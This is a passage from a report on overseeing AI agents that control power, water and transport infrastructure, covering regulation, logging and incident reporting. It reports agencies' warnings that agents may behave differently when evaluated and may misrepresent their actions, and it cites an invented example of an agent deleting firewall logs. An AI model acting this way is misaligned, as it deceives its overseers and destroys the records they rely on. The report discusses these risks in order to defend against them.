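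The weakest recommendation in the May guidance is that several agents jointly approve actions with moderate stakes. This may catch a mistake in one agent's reasoning, but agents that all read the same stuck sensor will agree on the wrong answer. The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated. If so, even a very long run of tests without failures could make an agent seem safer than it will be in service.

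The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice about low-risk tasks and human review in August, after an incident involving an agent.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. It classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in managing and operating road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Railways aren't on this list, because the EU regulates the safety of trains and track equipment mainly through its railway laws.

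The Act doesn't make clear which agents are safety components. Its definition, as adopted in 2024, includes any component whose failure endangers people or property. But one of its explanatory recitals describes the safety components of infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function, such as a system that monitors water pressure. On that reading, a learned safety gate for a pump would be high-risk but the agent running the pump might not be, even though the agent's mistakes are the reason for having the gate. The European Commission has drafted guidelines on classifying such systems, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

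A company that supplies a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which may involve backups, and must resist attempts to manipulate its data.

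These duties are sensible but set no measurable standard. Britain's flight-plan system had a backup, but within seconds it failed on the same input as the main computer. A person may also press a stop button too late, and the Act doesn't specify how quickly they must be able to use it.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation delayed them. The regulation came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the category that includes infrastructure. The date for AI built into regulated products is 2 August 2028.

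Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the delay was partly meant to give companies time to get the technical standards they need. This is reasonable because "as resilient as possible" is hard to test without a standard. CISA and ASD's ACSC also found that existing international AI standards mostly suit office IT, not operational technology. But the delay gives companies another 16 months to install agents before the duties begin. The 2024 text largely exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin unless their design later changes significantly, although it sets a separate deadline for systems intended for public authorities.

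### American laws and grid standards

Montana's Right to Compute Act, enacted in 2025, is one of the few American laws that directly address AI that controls infrastructure. It requires whoever deploys such a system to develop a risk-management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as the one from the US standards institute NIST. The act doesn't limit what the AI may do.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also from 2025, applies to the large developers of the most capable models, not to the utilities that use them. Developers must publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office. The law targets catastrophes, so a bad switching command that left a district without power for an hour would probably not have to be reported.

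NERC writes the mandatory standards for the North American grid. According to the Energy Central blog post *AI and Critical Infrastructure*, NERC has acknowledged that electricity companies will come under heavy pressure to let AI make operational decisions. NERC's cybersecurity standards cover a computer if its failure or misuse could harm the main transmission grid within 15 minutes, so they would probably cover an agent that can open breakers at a large substation, whether or not it uses a learned model. The company would then have to control who can log in and how staff change the software, but these controls would not show whether the agent makes good decisions.

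### New York's inquiry

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electricity, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days and to disclose their AI policies, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The commission will compare those policies with common frameworks for governing AI. It is concerned that false outputs, misconfiguration, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness" could make infrastructure less safe and reliable.

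Walton (2026) calls this an audit in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, but in this first step the utilities describe their own systems. The commission defines AI broadly, as a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" towards goals that people set. A demand forecast and an agent that operates valves could both qualify. The lists will be much more useful if the utilities also state, for each system, whether it uses a learned model, which equipment it can command, and whether a person has to approve its commands.

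Even a complete list would not show what the systems did on a particular day. Utilities need logs for that, and many may not have adequate ones. One expert told Wilden in October 2026 that most utilities could not reconstruct an AI system's inputs, its actions and the reasons for them. *Companies are failing to keep up with AI's sprawl* (Geller, 2026) reports a survey, not specific to utilities, in which three-quarters of organisations said they were not fully overseeing the accounts that agents and other AI tools use.

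### What a log has to hold

In the earlier example, the water tank is 95% full but its level sensor is stuck at 60%. The agent runs the pump for an hour, which would add 15%, and the tank starts to overflow after 20 minutes. Investigators would need at least the following records to find out why.

| Record | Entry for the tank | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, with their source and time | Level sensor: 60% at 9.59 | Did the agent have bad data, or reason badly from good data? |
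| Versions | Model, instructions, tools and settings in use | Did a recent change cause the mistake? |
| Proposed command | Run the pump for one hour | Did the agent choose this, or did another program alter it? |
| Check results | Gate predicted 75%, below its limit of 90% | Why did the gate release the command? |
| Approval | Released automatically under a standing rule | Who could have stopped it, and what did they see? |
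| Equipment response | Pump started at 10.00 | Did the equipment do as it was told? |
| Physical outcome | Overflow detector wet at 10.20 | What happened, and when? |

The measurement of the physical outcome has to come from an instrument that neither the agent nor the gate used. The stuck sensor would have shown 60% for the whole hour, so a log based on it would contain no sign of an overflow. CISA and ASD's ACSC describe an audit trail of timestamps, inputs and outputs. That may be enough for their example, a maintenance program that only reads data, but not for an agent that moves equipment.

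A log should also record the agent's original choice separately from any correction. On Interstate 24, a record of the policy's ranking before the mask was applied would have shown how often the mask removed the top-ranked option, which readers can't determine from the published figures.

Records also need accurate clocks, as investigators of the Iberian blackout found. If two agents issue commands half a second apart and their clocks may differ by a second, the log can't show which agent acted first.

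### Why an agent is harder to investigate than a program

Investigators of the Tsuen Wan collision reran the same signalling software, and the simulated trains collided too. A mistake by an agent built on a language model may be harder to reproduce. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, such an agent can act differently on apparently identical prompts, because of randomness in the model or small differences in the information it receives.

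Suppose an agent makes a particular mistake with probability *q* each time it faces the same situation. The number of independent replays needed for a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once is

*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *q*)

If *q* is 2%, investigators need about 148 replays. They could run that many in a day, but only if they still have the same model, instructions and inputs. If the supplier has withdrawn that version of the model, the original log may be the only evidence left.

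Many agents also write out their reasoning, and the agencies recommend monitoring it. This reasoning may help investigators decide where to look, but it doesn't prove why an agent acted. The agencies warn that agents can misrepresent what they have done, and recommend checking the agents' reports against system logs and several independent monitors.

The agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a person review any request to delete records. They illustrate the risk with an invented scenario in which someone asks an agent to install a security update and "clean up" the firewall logs, and the agent deletes them because its permissions allow it.

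Giving the agent its own identity keeps its commands from appearing under an operator's name, but it doesn't show who or what caused the agent to act. For example, an attacker could use a trusted agent to approve payments, and the resulting records would look legitimate. The log should therefore also identify the person, program or alarm that started each task.

The AI Act generally requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. That is too short for some faults, such as the error at Tsuen Wan, which had been in the software for 20 months before the collision. Operators should keep the history of versions, settings and approvals for as long as the system is in use, though they don't have to store every sensor reading for years.

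The agencies note that agents' logs can be huge, repetitive and poorly structured, so more logging doesn't always help. A practical solution is to give every command a number and attach that number to each related record, from the first sensor reading to the physical outcome. Investigators could then retrieve one command's history without reading everything the agent logged that day.

### Who has to report a failure

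Most reporting duties depend on how much harm an event caused, not on what kind of software caused it. Under NERC's reporting standard, a large electricity company must report an uncontrolled loss of at least 300 MW of demand that lasts 15 minutes or more. If an agent wrongly cut off 50 MW for three hours, the event would fall below the 300 MW threshold, even though customers would go without 150 megawatt-hours, twice the 75 megawatt-hours lost in the smallest event that meets it.

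Since 2021, the American road-safety regulator has required companies to report certain crashes involving self-driving cars. This requirement does not cover a car that blocks an ambulance without hitting anything, because that is not a crash. Such failures made up much of the trouble with self-driving cars in San Francisco in December 2025. Counts of them differ widely because Waymo counted stops, while the city counted problems that came to its attention.

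The AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. For infrastructure, the 2024 text defines these as a "serious and irreversible disruption" of its management or operation. Taken literally, that excludes a 45-minute power cut, however many people it affects, unless it also causes serious harm to people, property or the environment. Amendments to the Act postpone the first three sections of its chapter on high-risk systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The reporting duty is in a different chapter, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are among those postponed, so the duty will probably have little effect on infrastructure before December 2027.

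Public databases of AI incidents fill some of the gap, but they rely heavily on news reports. Journalists are much more likely to hear about a hundred taxis stopped on the roads of Wuhan than about a pump that ran for an hour too long.

### Why few recorded failures involve learned agents

One reason is that few agents have had direct control of infrastructure, most of them only for a short time. But the reporting system would also miss many of their failures. When an operator follows an agent's bad advice, the record may show only that the operator issued the command. When a gate blocks a dangerous command, there is no harm to report. When something goes wrong, the company may not publish the cause; Baidu had not done so by September. And when a failure has several causes, the agent's part may be hard to isolate, as with Waymo's backlog of requests in San Francisco.

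Suppose agents send 200 wrong commands in a year. Safeguards block 150 of them, and another 45 cause too little harm to report. Of the five reportable events that remain, only two have logs showing that an agent chose the command. A national database would then contain two agent failures, or 1% of the wrong commands. Calculating a failure rate from either the two recorded failures or the 200 wrong commands would also require the total number of commands the agents sent.

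The small number of recorded failures is therefore weak evidence that agents are safe and no evidence that they are dangerous. Regulators could learn more by adding a question to existing incident forms about whether a learned model chose, recommended or checked the command. Inventories like New York's could show how many such systems are in use, and operators could add the number of commands each one sends.

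Operators should also report commands that a safeguard stopped just in time, at least when the agent would otherwise have caused serious harm. These reports are useful only if they reach the people who maintain the equipment, including those at other companies that use the same agent. Washington's Metrorail developed a circuit test after its near-collisions in 2005, but the technicians who needed the test did not know about it.
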